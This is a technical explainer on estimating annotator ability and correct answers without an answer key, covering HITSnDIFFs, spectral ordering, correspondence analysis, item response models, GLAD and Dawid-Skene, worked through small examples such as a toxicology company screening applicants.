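You could in principle run the averaging for a while and sort the scores before they become equal. On a large dataset, though, it's hard to know when to stop, and eventually the differences are smaller than the computer's rounding errors. HITSnDIFFs avoids this by keeping track of the differences between neighbouring scores, which are all zero for the useless leading eigenvector. The algorithm works as follows:

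1. Start with a random difference between each person and the next, in whatever order the rows happen to be.
2. Add the differences up to get scores, with the first person at 0.
3. Compute each option's weight as the mean of its choosers' scores.
4. Compute each person's new score as the mean of their options' weights.
5. Take the differences between neighbouring scores, and rescale them so that their squares sum to 1.
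6. Repeat from step 2 until the differences stop changing, then add them up once more and sort people by the result.

The rescaling in step 5 prevents the differences from fading away.

For the four applicants, one round multiplies the three differences by this matrix, again shown times 18:

| | Dana to Eli | Eli to Farah | Farah to Gus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana to Eli | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Eli to Farah | 3 | 6 | 3 |
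| Farah to Gus | 2 | 7 | 12 |

Its first row is calculated from Eli's row of U minus Dana's, which is -6, 3, 3 and 0. The row's entries are the sum of these numbers from the second onwards (3 + 3 + 0 = 6), the sum from the third onwards (3 + 0 = 3) and the last number alone (0).

The leading eigenvector of the difference matrix has the proportions 1, 2.97 and 7.83, with an eigenvalue of 0.83, the same as the second eigenvalue of U. Adding the differences up gives scores proportional to

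Dana 0, Eli 1, Farah 3.97, Gus 11.80

These scores put the annotators in the right order, although the best annotator has the lowest score. The gaps between scores don't measure differences in ability. Equally spaced abilities of 4, 3, 2 and 1 explain the responses perfectly, yet there is a large gap before Gus because nobody shares his answers to questions 1 and 3. An organiser who needs twenty people can take the twenty best-ranked, but a gap in the scores isn't a reliable place to set a cut-off.

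On question 3, the final option weights are 0 for A, 2.49 for B and 11.80 for C, which puts the options in order of quality even though B was the most popular answer. Mitra's thesis instead identifies the correct answers by adding up the estimated abilities of the annotators who chose each option, so an option's popularity also affects the result. The result can depend on where the ability scale has its zero. If the scores are reversed so that Dana's is highest, the sum favours B on question 3 when Gus's score is set to 0, and A when the average score is set to 0.

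### Deciding which end is the top

Reversing the order of a matrix's rows leaves the 1s consecutive, so the order alone doesn't show which end has the best annotators. To decide, Chen and colleagues compare how much the annotators at each end disagree among themselves. Less disagreement suggests the better end, because good annotators tend to choose the correct option, while weak ones guess and give different answers.

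The measure of disagreement is entropy. For each item, find the share p of the group that chose each option, and compute

H = -Σ p log₂ p

H is 0 bits if everyone in the group chose the same option and 1 bit if they split evenly between two options. The rule averages H over all items for the tenth of the annotators at each end, and takes the end with the lower average as the top. With a hundred applicants, it compares the ten at one end with the ten at the other.

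Four people can't be divided into tenths, so the example uses halves. Dana and Eli agree on questions 1 and 2 and disagree on question 3, so their average entropy is (0 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.33 bits. Farah and Gus agree only on question 2, so their average is 0.67 bits. Dana's end is the top because its average is lower, and the ranking is Dana, Eli, Farah, Gus.

The entropy rule can work even when most of the crowd is not competent. In the earlier example, three annotators were 45 per cent accurate and two were 95 per cent accurate, and assuming that most people beat chance put the two experts last. On two-option questions, the experts would agree about 90 per cent of the time, for an average entropy of 0.10 bits. Two of the weaker annotators would agree about half the time, for an average of 0.50 bits. As long as the ranking has put the experts together at one end, the entropy rule identifies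 them.

It fails when weak annotators agree with each other, for example because they share a misconception or fall for the same tempting wrong answer. Weak annotators also agree under the graded response model, which doesn't include guessing, so the least able nearly all choose the worst option. If the items are also so hard that good annotators disagree, the bottom of the ranking has the lower entropy. In Chen and colleagues' simulations of this case, the ranking came out almost exactly reversed. They consider the setup unrealistic because people who don't know an answer usually guess.

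### Why the order comes out right

The theorem applies when the responses are consistent, only one order of the annotators (and its reverse) makes the 1s consecutive, and every annotator has given the same number of answers. Sorting the annotators by the second eigenvector of U then gives that order. The proof also requires the shared answers to connect all the annotators.

The proof starts by putting the annotators in the correct order, which it may do even though the algorithm doesn't know that order. The entries in each row of U then never rise with distance from the diagonal. Farah's row, for instance, is 2, 5, 8, 3. Eli stands between Dana and Farah, so he must have chosen every option they share. Farah therefore shares at least as many options with Eli as with Dana.

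Dana and Eli are neighbours, and going from Dana's row to Eli's changes the entries by -6, 3, 3 and 0. Only the entry for Dana falls, because Eli is at least as close as Dana to everyone from Eli onwards. For any two neighbours, the entries up to and including the first neighbour's either fall or stay the same, and the rest rise or stay the same. Both rows sum to 1, so the total fall equals the total rise.

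Each entry of the difference matrix is the sum of such a row of changes from some point to the end. If that point is among the rises, the sum contains nothing negative. If it is among the falls, the sum leaves out only falls, and because the whole row sums to zero, the sum can't be negative either. So the difference matrix has no negative entries.

By the Perron-Frobenius theorem, a matrix without negative entries has a leading eigenvector without negative entries. The differences between neighbours' scores therefore all have the same sign, so the scores rise from one end of the line to the other. Sorting the annotators by score gives either the correct order or its reverse.

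The algorithm receives the rows in arbitrary order, so its difference matrix may contain negative entries. This doesn't affect the ranking, because each person gets the same score relative to the others whichever row they occupy.

The order isn't unique if, for example, two applicants give identical answers, in which case they get equal scores. The connection condition fails if some annotators share no answers with the rest. If Gus had chosen C on question 2, nobody else's score would have affected his, and the second eigenvector would have separated him from the other three without ranking them. This could easily happen if an organiser gave different questions to different groups. Each group needs to share some questions with another, and these overlaps must link all the groups.

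The proof relies on U being symmetric, which it is when everyone answers the same number of questions. If Farah had skipped a question, you could add an invented option that only she chose, so that her number of answers matched everyone else's. A column with a single 1 can't break the consecutive ones property, so the guarantee would hold for the padded data. But padding may change the ranking when the responses aren't consistent, so Mitra's thesis uses it only in the proof. In practice, the method averages over the answers people gave.

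The theorem gives no bound on how wrong the ranking can be when the responses are noisy. If Gus guesses A on question 3, no order makes the 1s consecutive, and HITSnDIFFs puts Eli at one end, then Dana and Farah in a tie, then Gus. Dana loses first place because Gus's lucky guess means she now shares her rarest answer with the weakest annotator. With sixty questions, a single guess would matter much less. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, proved an error bound for noisy responses, though a loose one.

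HITSnDIFFs can't identify a lone expert among guessers on two-option questions, no matter how many questions there are. Neither can any other method that uses only data on who chose which option.

### The link to correspondence analysis

The averaging step is much older than HITSnDIFFs. Statisticians call it reciprocal averaging, a standard way to compute a correspondence analysis, which assigns scores to the rows and columns of a table. Ecologists use it to order sites along a gradient, such as dry to wet, by the plants that grow there. A site's score is the average score of its species, and a species' score is the average score of the sites where it occurs.

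Correspondence analysis uses the same equations as those for annotators and options. It also discards the useless solution in which all scores are equal and takes the next eigenvector as its first axis. When the table has a column for each option of each question, the technique is called multiple correspondence analysis, and its first axis gives exactly the scores that HITSnDIFFs sorts. Users of correspondence analysis normally remove the equal part by subtracting the average score in every round, whereas HITSnDIFFs works with differences. The scores therefore aren't new, but Chen and colleagues add the link to consistent responses and item response theory, a fast procedure, and the entropy rule.

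The link also helps to interpret the scores, because correspondence analysis makes the scores of people who picked the same option as similar as possible relative to the overall spread. In the example, the answers to question 1 account for 90 per cent of the variance in the four scores, those to question 2 for 64 per cent and those to question 3 for 95 per cent. The average, 83 per cent, is the second eigenvalue. An organiser can use the separate percentages to see which questions the ranking depends on most.

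Correspondence analysis is also known to be sensitive to rare categories, and HITSnDIFFs inherits this sensitivity. An applicant who gives many rare answers will be far from everyone else, as Gus is, and in an extreme case the ranking may mainly separate that applicant from the rest. It would be sensible to look at the applicants with extreme scores and rerun the ranking without them before relying on the order.

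### Other ways to find the order

In 1976, Kellogg Booth and George Lueker published an algorithm that recovers a consecutive ones ordering without eigenvectors. It adds the columns one at a time and rules out the orders that would split a block. The result is a PQ-tree, a compact description of all the orders that remain. At some points in the tree you may rearrange the branches freely, and at others you may only reverse them. For the four applicants, the tree would have a single branching point, where you could only reverse the order Dana, Eli, Farah, Gus.

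The Booth-Lueker algorithm is the fastest known, but it is useless for ranking real applicants. A single answer that breaks the pattern, such as Gus's lucky guess, makes it report that no order exists.

The spectral algorithm of Atkins and colleagues, usually called ABH after their initials, solves the ideal case and also returns an order when the data are noisy. It begins with the number of answers each pair of people share. From these counts it forms a matrix called the Laplacian, which has each person's total shared with everyone else on the diagonal and the negative of each pair's count elsewhere. ABH sorts people by the eigenvector with the second-smallest eigenvalue, known as the Fiedler vector. This is the list of scores that minimises

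Σ (answers shared by i and j) × (sᵢ - sⱼ)²

over all pairs, among lists with an average of zero and a fixed spread. People who share many answers therefore get similar scores.

*Convex Relaxations for Permutation Problems* (2013) explains that, without noise, the Fiedler vector recovers the exact order. If several orders are possible, the full version of ABH finds them all. Concas, Fenu and Rodriguez (2017) implement it in *PQser*, which returns the orders as a PQ-tree. They also warn that a repeated second-smallest eigenvalue can substantially affect an approximate solution. The eigenvector isn't unique in that case, so the order may depend on which one the computer returns. HITSnDIFFs would have the same problem if its second eigenvalue were repeated.

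When everyone answers the same number of items, HITSnDIFFs is equivalent to ABH with a different count of shared answers, in which an answer that ten people gave counts a tenth as much as it would if only one person had given it. This is because the rows of U then sum to 1, so the Laplacian built from U has the same eigenvectors as U, with the order of the eigenvalues reversed. Since the entries of U fall with distance from the diagonal, Atkins and colleagues' theorem would also prove that HITSnDIFFs ranks annotators correctly in the ideal case.

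For the four applicants both methods find the same order, but the spacing is different:

| | Dana | Eli | Farah | Gus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HITSnDIFFs | 0 | 1 | 3.97 | 11.80 |
| ABH | 0 | 1 | 4.90 | 19.07 |

Chen and colleagues think HITSnDIFFs copes better with noise than ABH, as it did in their tests, because its scores are more evenly spaced. Scores are running totals of the differences between neighbours. If noise reverses the sign of a small difference, two neighbours swap places, but if it reverses a large one, everybody beyond that point moves. ABH's differences vary more, from 1 to 14.2 in the example compared with 1 to 7.8 for HITSnDIFFs, so it is more exposed to these errors. Chen and colleagues support this informal argument with simulations instead of a proof.

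### Running times

Let m be the number of annotators, n the number of items and t the number of rounds until the scores settle. The work then grows as follows:

| Method | Growth in work | If no perfect order exists |
|---|---|---|
| Booth-Lueker | mn | No ranking |
| HITSnDIFFs | mnt | Ranking |
| ABH, according to Chen and colleagues | mnt + m²t | Ranking |
| ABH, according to Mitra's thesis | mn per round | Ranking |

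HITSnDIFFs is fast because it never writes out the matrix U. Computing every entry would take work proportional to m²n, and for 100,000 annotators U would have ten billion entries. HITSnDIFFs instead averages directly over the answers, which requires only two passes through the data in each round.

The two entries for ABH contradict each other, and the thesis appears to be right. Multiplying by the Laplacian also takes two passes through the answers, plus one multiplication per person for the diagonal. The work isn't proportional to m² unless a program stores the diagonal as a full matrix. ABH may still need more rounds, but the speed advantage that Chen and colleagues claim probably comes partly from their implementation.

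Chen and colleagues timed the methods on 100 items with increasing numbers of annotators. The time for HITSnDIFFs grew in proportion to the number of annotators, while the time for both of their versions of ABH grew with the square of that number. With more than a thousand annotators, working with differences was about 20 per cent faster than removing the leading eigenvector and then computing the second. Fitting a graded response model was slower by orders of magnitude, even though that program was given the correct order of the options. ABH was slightly faster than HITSnDIFFs when there were few annotators and many items. The toxicology company has only 6,000 answers to process, so it can choose between these methods on accuracy alone.

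## How HITSnDIFFs performed in tests

Chen and colleagues ran most of their tests on simulated annotators, whose abilities they had set. Testing a ranking method requires knowing the annotators' true order, and they found no such order in the public datasets for comparing truth discovery methods, since nobody can observe ability directly.

They scored each ranking by its Spearman correlation with the true one. If d is the difference between an annotator's estimated and true rank, and there are m annotators and no ties, the correlation is

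1 - 6Σd²/(m(m² - 1))

The rank correlation is 1 for a perfect ranking, about 0 for a random one and -1 for a reversed one. Swapping Dana and Eli in the list of four applicants gives 0.8. The measure covers the whole list, but the toxicology company only needs the top 20 of 100. If abilities and estimates follow a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.9 means that about 15 of the 20 highest-ranked applicants are among the 20 most able, while a correlation of 0.7 means that only 11 or 12 are.

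### Simulating annotators with and without guessing

Chen and colleagues generated the answers from three item response models. One was the graded response model. Another was R. Darrell Bock's nominal model of 1972, which gives each option h its own discrimination αₕ and intercept βₕ:

Pₕ = exp(αₕθ + βₕ)/Σ exp(αₗθ + βₗ)

The sum runs over all the options of the item. The option with the largest α is the correct one, because its probability approaches 1 as ability grows. The third model, which Samejima published in 1979, adds a hidden "don't know" option to Bock's. Anyone who falls under that option guesses among the real options with equal probability.

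For example, an item might have three options with α = 0, 8 and 16 and β = 0, 1.6 and 0, and a hidden option with α = -8 and β = 1.6. The chances of choosing the worst, middle and best options are then:

| Ability | Bock's model | Samejima's guessing model |
|---|---|---|
| -1 | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| 0 | 0.14, 0.71, 0.14 | 0.22, 0.55, 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.00, 0.00, 1.00 | 0.00, 0.00, 1.00 |

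The models agree about strong annotators. Weak ones nearly all choose the worst option in Bock's model and scatter in Samejima's.

In the default test, 100 annotators answered 100 items with three options each. Chen and colleagues drew abilities at random between 0 and 1, difficulties between -0.5 and 0.5, and discriminations between 0 and 10. For the graded response model they halved the discriminations, which makes its curves about as steep as those of Bock's model. The difficulties average half a unit below the abilities, so the test is fairly easy for these annotators.

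### The competing methods

The competitors included ABH, HITS and three truth discovery methods that build on HITS. TruthFinder treats a person's score as the probability that they are right, and an option's score as the probability that at least one of its choosers is right. Ten choosers who are each right half the time would give an option a score of 0.999, so in a crowd of a hundred nearly every option looks true. Investment and PooledInvestment let people invest their current score in the options they choose and earn returns from them. Neither method converges, and their results depend on the starting values, so Chen and colleagues stopped both after ten rounds.

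Two further baselines used information that an organiser without an answer key wouldn't have. One used the correct answers to rank people by how many they got right. The other used the order of each item's options, from worst to best, to fit a graded response model with the GIRTH software package.

The comparison left out the methods that estimate competence from pairwise agreement. It also left out Dawid and Skene's 1979 method, which uses EM to estimate how often each annotator confuses one class with another. That method assumes all items have the same classes, such as dog, cat and rabbit, but option B on one quiz question is unrelated to option B on the next. Mitra's thesis, however, included it in tests of the first version of HITSnDIFFs. According to the abstract, HITSnDIFFs was more accurate than the other fast methods and competitive with the slower ones.

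### Results on simulated data

Chen and colleagues published the accuracies as plots without a table of values, so it's possible to compare the order of the methods but not the exact gaps. The main plots also leave out negative correlations. Most of these experiments used Samejima's guessing model:

| What varied | Result for HITSnDIFFs |
|---|---|
| Number of items (all three models) | At least as accurate as every other method, including both baselines |
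| Number of annotators | The same, except in the smallest crowd, where both baselines won |
| Number of options | Most accurate, slightly ahead of counting right answers |
| Difficulty | Ahead of its competitors at all seven levels |
| Chance that a person answers an item | Still accurate with many answers missing |
| Noise removed, so that responses are consistent | Recovered the true order, as only ABH also did |

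HITSnDIFFs matched the fitted model on data from the graded response model, which is surprising because a good fit of the correct model, with the order of the options given, should be hard to beat. The package probably did not fit the model well. It didn't work at all when there were many items, and it did poorly on Samejima's data because the graded response model doesn't account for guessing.

In the test on consistent responses, evenly spread abilities would have made the response matrix symmetric, and no rule could have determined which end was the top. Chen and colleagues therefore put 90 per cent of the annotators in the upper half of the ability range. The bottom tenth then covers about nine times as much of the range as the top tenth, so its members disagree more, as the entropy rule requires. The test confirms that the algorithm finds the order, but this choice of population had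 already determined which end was the top.

In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues compared HITSnDIFFs with ABH at different levels of item discrimination. They spaced the abilities and difficulties evenly, gave all items the same discrimination at each level, and generated the responses repeatedly. HITSnDIFFs ranked annotators more accurately than ABH, and each annotator's rank varied less between runs. The differences between neighbouring scores also varied much less than in ABH, which supports their explanation of why HITSnDIFFs is more robust to noise.

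They also found that their own fast version of ABH takes so long because it needs many rounds. The number of rounds grew in proportion to a constant that has to be large for the mathematics to work. With 100 annotators and 10,000 items, a single round took about as long as a round of HITSnDIFFs.

### Weak questions and reversed rankings

Chen and colleagues tested HITSnDIFFs with the maximum discrimination set to 2.5, 5, 10, 20 and 40. It stayed accurate at every setting except 2.5, which for the graded response model means discriminations between 0 and 1.25. At that setting, on an average item with a threshold at 0, the weakest annotator has a 50 per cent chance of clearing the threshold and the strongest has a 65 per cent chance. The strongest annotator's chance is 92 per cent at the default setting.

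The low accuracy at 2.5 comes mostly from the questions. By a standard approximation, even a method given the exact properties of every question would reach a correlation of only about 0.7. A company with questions like these would have to ask many more of them or write better ones.

The other failure, the reversed ranking on hard items, is more worrying. It occurred under both models without guessing. Suppose an item has thresholds at 0.75 and 1.25 and a discrimination of 5, which is as steep as the default graded response items get. The chances of each choice, and the resulting entropy, are:

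| Annotator | Worst | Middle | Best | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest (θ = 0) | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.17 bits |
| Strongest (θ = 1) | 0.22 | 0.55 | 0.22 | 1.44 bits |
| Weakest, if guessing evenly | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.58 bits |

The entropy rule therefore picks the wrong end of the ranking as the expert end here. If the weakest annotators guessed instead, it would pick the right end, but only by a small margin. This fits the results under Samejima's model, where the ranking stayed accurate on hard items.

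Chen and colleagues call this setup unrealistic, which doesn't fit their own account of the simulations. They say the two models without guessing represent crowdsourcing, where workers usually don't guess. By that description, the failure occurs in the setting that many users of the method would be in. The toxicology company is also likely to set hard questions, because easy ones won't separate specialists from competent vets.

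A reversed ranking is easy to correct if you have any outside evidence. The company could give the same questions to two or three toxicologists whose competence it already trusts, and check which end of the ranking they are near. That takes far less of their time than writing an answer key.

### Six real quizzes

Chen and colleagues also tried the methods on six multiple-choice quizzes that other researchers had collected to study how to find a few experts in a crowd.

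| Quiz | People | Questions | Options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 50 | 24 | 5 |
| English | 63 | 30 | 5 |
| IT | 36 | 25 | 4 |
| Medicine | 45 | 36 | 4 |
| Pokémon | 55 | 20 | 6 |
| Science | 111 | 20 | 5 |

Nobody knows these people's true abilities, so Chen and colleagues ranked them by number of right answers and used that ranking as the reference. On average, PooledInvestment and HITS came slightly closer to it than HITSnDIFFs did. HITSnDIFFs was far ahead on two of the six quizzes, and no method was consistently the best. ABH did badly and had negative correlations on two quizzes. Chen and colleagues plotted these as positive to keep the chart simple.

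A count of right answers on 20 questions is a rough reference for judging a ranking. Suppose people's true accuracies average 50 per cent, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Over 20 questions, the standard deviation in right answers would be 3 from real differences in accuracy and about 2.1 from luck. The count would then have a correlation of about 0.8 with true accuracy, so even a perfect ranking would score only about 0.8 when compared with the count.

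The reference may also favour some methods. HITS gives people higher scores for choosing popular options. Where the popular option is usually right, this is close to counting right answers, and the same lucky guesses raise both scores. HITSnDIFFs also uses which wrong option people chose. Even if this improves its ranking, comparison with the reference doesn't measure that improvement.

Chen and colleagues reply that the quizzes have few questions, which limits how well they can separate people, and that no method was best on all six. They add that the competitors other than ABH performed much like one another, while HITSnDIFFs stood out on two quizzes. They take this as a sign that it is useful on different kinds of data.

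The first point is fair, but many screening tests would be about as short. The third doesn't help an organiser much, who can't know in advance whether a test resembles the two quizzes where HITSnDIFFs led or the other four. With six small quizzes and a noisy reference, a slight difference in the averages isn't good evidence for HITS or PooledInvestment either, so the quizzes don't show which of the three methods ranks real people best.

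### Simulations based on real tests

Chen and colleagues combined real and invented data by simulating students taking an actual American history test. They used the estimated difficulty, discrimination and guessing floor of 40 questions from Christine DeMars's textbook *Item Response Theory* (2010), which 2,692 real students had answered. They then simulated new students with normally distributed abilities, generating ten datasets with 100 students each and ten with 2,692.

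HITSnDIFFs was more accurate than every other method except the two informed baselines, and its accuracy varied less between datasets. It may have trailed the baselines partly because the three-parameter model behind the simulation determines only whether a student answers correctly, not which wrong option they pick, so HITSnDIFFs couldn't use that information. This is probably the most relevant result for the toxicology company, which has the same number of people and not many more questions. It suggests the method can do well on a realistic test, but an answer key would still improve the ranking.

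Vania and colleagues analyzed 29 language datasets, treating language models as the test-takers, and found that the most discriminating questions tend to be either very easy or very hard. In another simulation, Chen and colleagues generated ten datasets with this pattern, each with 100 annotators and 100 questions, and again report strong results for HITSnDIFFs.

The method's developers ran all of these tests. A brief search found no independent replication and no later study comparing HITSnDIFFs with other methods. Chen and colleagues have published their code and the quiz data, with a notebook that redraws every figure, so repeating the tests should be fairly easy.

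### Whether wrong answers have a fixed order

In all three simulation models, each item's options have a fixed order from worst to best. The simulations therefore don't test HITSnDIFFs on items whose wrong answers have no such order, as when two wrong options reflect different misunderstandings and neither is closer to the truth.

Smith, Kazmi and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing item response theory models for ranking incorrect response options*, looked for such an order in a 47-item physics test on force and motion, in which most items had five to nine options. They fitted Bock's model without specifying which answers were correct, then ranked each item's options by α. They did this separately for two samples, with 12,388 and 9,875 sets of responses.

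The correct option came first on every item in both samples. This is encouraging for ability discovery, because it means that a model with a single ability could identify the right answers to a real test without a key. The order of the wrong options, however, differed between the samples for most items. These are three of them, with options of about equal merit joined by an equals sign:

| Item | First sample, best to worst | Second sample, best to worst |
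|---|---|---|
| 19 | B, A, E, D = F, C, G, H | B, A, D, C, G, H, F, E |
| 22 | A, C, B, D, G, E = F | A, E, C, B, G, F, D |
| 34 | E, F = A, D, C, B | E, B, F, A, D, C |

Smith and colleagues had expected any differences to come from rarely chosen options, since a few students can shift the estimates for those. Item 19 fits that explanation. Fewer than 1 per cent of the first sample chose E or F, and without those two options, the rest rank in the same order in both samples. But on item 34, the most common wrong answer, B, ranked as the worst option in one sample and the best wrong option in the other. Seven items showed this kind of reversal.

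Smith and colleagues don't have a full explanation. They point out that students in the second sample chose the less common options more often, which may have made the estimates for those options more reliable. The order may also depend on who takes the test. If a misconception is common among good students at one university and weak students at another, the same wrong answer will indicate different levels of ability in the two places.

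HITSnDIFFs works out the order afresh for each group, so it doesn't need an order that holds everywhere. The toxicology company should still avoid using option weights from one batch of applicants to score the next. It should also be cautious about how much the wrong answers can contribute. In a batch of 100, an option with a 1 per cent share has one chooser, and its weight is that person's score. If samples of around 10,000 produced conflicting orders, a hundred applicants are unlikely to establish a reliable one, so the small lead that HITSnDIFFs had over counting right answers in some simulations may disappear on a real test.

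Fitting Bock's model directly would be even harder with so few people. Smith and colleagues follow a guideline of at least ten respondents for each parameter. The toxicology test has 240 options with two parameters each, so it would need 4,800 applicants. Leaving out the less common options doesn't help much. When Smith and colleagues did this with the physics test, 22 of the 47 items kept only one wrong option with a consistent place in the ranking, and another 18 kept two.

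## Item response models fitted without an answer key

Bock's model needs thousands of applicants because it has two parameters for every option. Models that treat all the wrong options of an item alike need far fewer. The Rasch model has one difficulty per question and one ability per person, so the toxicology company would have 160 numbers to estimate from its 6,000 answers. It would also have to estimate the correct answer to each of the 60 questions.

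The usual procedure alternates between the two halves of the problem:

1. Take the majority vote on each item as a first estimate of its answer.
2. Mark everyone against these answers, and adjust the abilities and item properties to fit the marks better.
3. From the abilities and item properties, compute the probability of each possible answer to each item.
4. Repeat from step 2 with these probabilities in place of the majority vote, until the values settle.

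From the second round on, annotators get fractions of a mark. If "yes" has a 0.7 probability of being correct, those who said "yes" get 0.7 of a mark and those who said "no" get 0.3. This method adds item properties to the EM loop that Zhang and colleagues ran after their spectral step.

### Two rounds by hand

Suppose five applicants answer six yes-no questions, and the correct answer to every question happens to be yes.

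| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Q6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hana | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Ivo | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Jonas | yes | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Kira | yes | no | yes | no | no | yes |
| Leo | yes | yes | no | no | no | yes |

The majority is right on every question except Q5, where three of the five said no. Marked against the majority vote, Hana and Ivo get 5 out of 6, Kira and Leo get 4, and Jonas gets 3.

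For the Rasch model, step 2 adjusts each person's ability in proportion to the difference between their marks and the number the model predicts, raising it if they have more marks than predicted. It adjusts each question's difficulty by the same rule, except that more marks than predicted lowers the difficulty. This example moves every value by half the difference.

All abilities and difficulties start at 0, so the model predicts 3 marks for each person and 2.5 for each question. Hana has 2 marks more than predicted, so her ability becomes 1. Q5 has 3 marks, half a mark more than predicted, so its difficulty becomes -0.25.

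Step 3 weights each person's vote on a question by θ - b, their ability minus the question's difficulty, which is the logarithm of their odds of being right. On Q5, the two votes for yes weigh 1.25 each, or 2.5 in total. The votes for no weigh 0.25 for Jonas and 0.75 each for Kira and Leo, or 1.75 in total. The difference is 0.75, so the probability of yes is 1/(1 + exp(-0.75)), or about 0.68, after one round, even though the majority voted no.

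| | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ability of Hana and Ivo | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| Ability of Kira and Leo | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Ability of Jonas | 0.00 | -0.71 |
| Difficulty of Q5 | -0.25 | 0.33 |
| Probability of yes on Q2 and Q3 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Probability of yes on Q4 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Probability of yes on Q5 | 0.68 | 0.96 |

In the second round, Kira gets 3.54 marks where the model predicts 4.35, so her ability falls. Q5 becomes the hardest question. Jonas, Kira and Leo now have abilities below its difficulty, which gives each of them less than an even chance of being right, so their "no" votes count as evidence for "yes".

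A probability of 0.96 is far too confident for thirty answers from five people. More rounds would make the overconfidence worse. Hana and Ivo now have nearly perfect scores, and their estimated abilities would keep rising because no finite ability fits a perfect score best. Most programs prevent this with a prior, a starting distribution that makes extreme abilities less plausible.

### Why the majority vote is the starting point

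If the loop starts from the opposite of the majority vote, Hana and Ivo each get 1 mark out of 6 and an ability of -1. Every later step mirrors the calculation above, and Jonas ranks first. Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* that, in the one- and two-parameter models, the mirror-image solution comes from reversing the key and changing the sign of every ability and difficulty.

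The starting point determines which solution the loop reaches. Wullschleger and colleagues start each ability at 2(a - 0.5), where a is the share of the person's responses that match the majority, so anyone who usually agrees with the majority starts above zero. Their priors on ability are symmetric about zero, so in these two models only the starting point favours the right solution over its mirror image.

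They argue that the ranking is likely to be reversed only if more than half the labels are wrong, and that such data would be useless anyway. But the data could still be useful, since a few trusted answers would be enough to flip a reversed ranking back.

Other researchers have built the preference into the model, either with a prior that favours positive abilities or with a constraint. Swartz, Haitovsky and colleagues (2004) propose constraints in *Bayesian identifiability and misclassification in multinomial data*, such as requiring that an assessor be more likely to choose the true category than any particular wrong one. In their simplest case, a fallible assessor sorts patients into two categories and all the priors are flat. They show that if both solutions are kept, the estimated share of patients in each category is one half whatever the data, because the estimate averages the two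 solutions. Abilities averaged over the two solutions would be zero for the same reason.

### GLAD

Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues published a widely used model of this kind, GLAD, in *Whose Vote Should Count More* (2009). They designed it for people who sort images into two categories. The chance of a correct label is

P = 1/(1 + exp(-θs))

where s is a positive number that is large for easy images, and 1/s is the difficulty. In the Rasch model difficulty shifts the curve sideways, whereas in GLAD it only changes the slope. Every curve passes through an even chance at θ = 0.

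| Item | GLAD, θ = 2 | GLAD, θ = 0.5 | Rasch, θ = 2 | Rasch, θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard (s = 0.25 or b = 2) | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Medium (s = 1 or b = 0) | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| Easy (s = 4 or b = -2) | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.92 |

As an item gets harder, every annotator's probability of answering correctly approaches one half in GLAD and zero in the Rasch model. GLAD is therefore more realistic for two-option questions on which people guess, while the Rasch model is better suited to trick questions.

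In GLAD, the log-odds of yes equal the item's easiness, s, times the difference between the summed abilities of those who said yes and those who said no. Once the abilities are set, difficulty affects how certain the answer is but not which answer wins. Difficulty still affects the ranking of annotators, because an error on an easy item lowers a person's estimated ability more than an error on a hard one.

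GLAD also describes the best screening questions poorly. Suppose specialists are right 95 per cent of the time on a hard two-option question, and everyone else 55 per cent. In GLAD, the ratio of two people's log-odds of answering correctly is the same on every item, here about 15 to 1. On an easier question that the others get right 75 per cent of the time, specialists would err about once in ten million answers under GLAD, so a single careless slip would badly lower a specialist's estimated ability. The three-parameter model avoids this problem because a high guessing floor and a steep curve can describe a question that only specialists can answer.

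Whitehill and colleagues first tested GLAD on labels simulated from the model, with 4 to 20 labellers and 2,000 images. The estimated abilities came closer to the true ones as the number of labellers grew. Another simulation had 50 labellers and 1,000 images, half of them hard. Good labellers were right on 95 per cent of the hard images, bad ones on 54 per cent, and everyone was right on the easy ones. GLAD chose the wrong label for 4.5 per cent of the images, compared with 8.4 per cent for a method that models labellers but not image difficulty, and 11.2 per cent for majority vote.

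The published description has 25 good labellers for every bad one, which is probably a slip, because a majority vote of such a crowd would almost never be wrong. With 48 bad labellers and 2 good ones, a majority vote would be wrong on roughly 10 per cent of the images, close to the reported figure.

In a test on real data, 20 online workers judged whether the smiles in 160 photographs were of the kind that also tightens the muscles around the eyes. GLAD agreed with two certified experts on 125 photographs, while majority vote agreed with them on 115. Answering "no" every time would have matched the experts on 102, so GLAD's gain over majority vote is worth having, though neither method did very well.

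Whitehill and colleagues also reran the fit from 50 random starting points and got almost the same accuracy every time. But they drew every starting ability from between 0 and 4, so none of the runs started near the mirror image, and the test doesn't rule out a reversal.

### Confusion matrices

An older model represents which mistakes each annotator makes. Dawid and Skene (1979) proposed it in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* for patient records whose true values are unknown. Each annotator has a confusion matrix, a table of the probability of each response for each true category. As before, the fitting loop repeats two steps. Given the current answers, you count how often each annotator gave each response to items of each category. Given those rates, you multiply the probabilities of all the responses to an item to find how likely each category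 is.

In the data that Dawid and Skene used, five anaesthetists rated 45 patients from 1 to 4 for fitness to undergo a general anaesthetic, and the first anaesthetist rated each patient three times. Swartz and colleagues reprint all the ratings. The first anaesthetist gave 14 patients a 2 on all three occasions. The second anaesthetist gave seven of these patients a 3, six a 2 and one a 1.

If those 14 patients belong in category 2, the second anaesthetist has a habit of rating one step too high. A confusion matrix captures this habit, so a 3 from this anaesthetist counts partly as evidence for a 2. A model with one ability per person would record a 57 per cent error rate and spread the errors over all the wrong categories.

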